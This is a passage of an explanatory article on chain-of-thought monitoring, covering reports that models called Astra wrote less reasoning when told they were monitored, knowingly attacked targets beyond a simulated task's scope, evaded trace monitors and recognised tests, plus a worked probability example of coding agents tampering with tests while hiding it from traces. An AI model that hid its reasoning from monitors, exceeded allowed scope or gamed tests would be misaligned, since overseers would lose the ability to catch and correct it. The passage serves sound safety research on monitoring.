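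Financial Express reports that Astra sometimes wrote substantially fewer reasoning tokens when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring its trace. In some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, it wrote none, leaving only tool calls in the record. A monitor has to judge those runs by the actions alone, and Guan and colleagues' monitor did worst under that condition. Like other blank traces, these don't prove that the model was hiding something.

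UK AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets outside the scope of a simulated cybersecurity task. According to Financial Express, Astra often acknowledged the limits of the task in its reasoning and then went beyond them. A monitor reading such a trace would have strong evidence that the model hadn't simply misunderstood the limits.

OpenAI also reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced roughly half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical essay, objects that OpenAI relies on monitoring for key evidence of Astra's alignment, including in the part of the system card that covers this simulation. The objection is serious because fewer flags could mean that the model misbehaved less, that the monitor missed more, or both. For example, if GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught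 80, 40 flags for Astra could represent 50 cases at the same detection rate or 100 cases at half that rate. To distinguish these possibilities, OpenAI would need a measure of misbehaviour that doesn't depend on the same monitor.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, covers safety researchers' complaint that the model reasons less in visible text. The decline was awkward for OpenAI because, as she notes, its chief scientist was among those who asked developers, in a 2025 paper, to report this kind of change. OpenAI did report the decline, though, and released the model with misalignment monitoring on all external use that involves tools. It is also investigating methods for reading activations.

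In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Thezvi expects trace monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, but thinks monitors that see both the trace and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

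### Why control and unwritten reasoning are increasing

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures controllability and no-CoT capability, which is what a model can solve without writing any reasoning first. As no-CoT capability rises, fewer tasks require a model to write out its reasoning, even if its habits stay the same and it has no tendency to hide anything.

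OpenAI found that no-CoT reasoning improved as base models (models before they learn to act as assistants) reached lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in ordinary text:

```
perplexity  =  exp( − average of ln P(actual next token) )
```

A model that gives each token in a text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8 on that text, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is a basic goal of training language models. If it also improves unwritten reasoning, developers will make traces less necessary just by building better models.

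Some architectural changes also helped models reason without a chain of thought, as one would expect when a network has more layers or runs the same layers several times. Inc. Russia links the decline in transparency partly to efforts to save computation, and long traces use a lot of it.

OpenAI reported in March that control declined with reinforcement learning. In November, it reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated data (training text that other models wrote) can increase control, which seems to contradict the earlier finding.

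Both can be true, because the March finding covers only one model and one kind of training. OpenAI followed OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, through reinforcement learning on maths, and its controllability fell by more than a factor of ten. Rewarding correct maths answers gives a model no reason to keep following instructions about how it writes its trace, and may make it worse at doing so. Reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks might instead teach a model to follow complicated instructions in everything it writes. Trace length could also contribute to the fall, since training often lengthens traces, and longer traces were harder to control.

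These explanations are plausible, and researchers could distinguish between them by training copies of one model on either maths alone or varied instructions, then comparing the copies' control over traces of equal length. For now, there is no good reason to expect more reinforcement learning to change controllability in the same direction in every model.

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the models they tested. This is compatible with a change in controllability, because a model may have more control over its trace without using it to mislead anyone. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control were no better at evading monitoring in some of the November study's trials. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect but concludes that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through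 their traces as they become more intelligent.

### Incriminating traces and innocent ones

A calculation with invented numbers shows that finding a plan to cheat in a trace should raise a developer's concern by a very different amount than finding no such plan should lower it.

Imagine that a coding agent carries out 10,000 tasks and tampers with the tests in 200 of them, or 2%. When it tampers, it writes a plan to do so in 60% of traces, which is 120 runs. Among the 9,800 honest runs, 20 traces also look incriminating, perhaps because the agent considered tampering and decided against it. Bayes' rule then gives

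```
P(tampered | incriminating)  =  120 / (120 + 20)     ≈  86%
P(tampered | innocent)       =   80 / (80 + 9,780)   ≈  0.8%
```

An incriminating trace raises the probability of tampering from 2% to 86%, and an innocent one lowers it to 0.8%. That still leaves 80 of the 200 cases of tampering with traces that look innocent. The table repeats the calculation for agents that write down their plans more or less often, with everything else unchanged.

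| Tampering runs whose trace reveals it | Chance of tampering after an incriminating trace | After an innocent trace |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 86% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.8% |

If an agent reveals its tampering only 10% of the time, an innocent trace is almost no evidence that it didn't tamper, because a dishonest agent can easily leave cheating out of its trace. But an incriminating trace from the same agent still raises the probability of tampering from 2% to 50%, because honest agents seldom write plans to cheat.

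An incriminating trace is still only a reason to investigate. If the agent tampered in only 1 run in 10,000, and the other rates were the same as in the first calculation, about 97% of incriminating traces would be false alarms. In this example, a developer can simply check whether the test files changed.

Which row of the table applies depends on the task and the model. A trace is more likely to reveal cheating that requires a lot of written reasoning than cheating that takes one small decision. An innocent-looking trace is less reassuring from GPT-6 Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI found Astra less likely to include incriminating information. A developer shouldn't count a missing trace as an innocent-looking one.

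Developers have to estimate these rates from tests, and the estimates for serious misconduct may be poor. As models misbehave less often, researchers have fewer cases for measuring how often traces reveal misconduct. Guan and colleagues hope that harmless tasks, such as finding which theorem an agent used, can supply some of this evidence, and they found some correlation between the two kinds of case in current models. Estimation is also harder if a model recognises tests, because it may write more or less openly when it thinks nobody is testing it.
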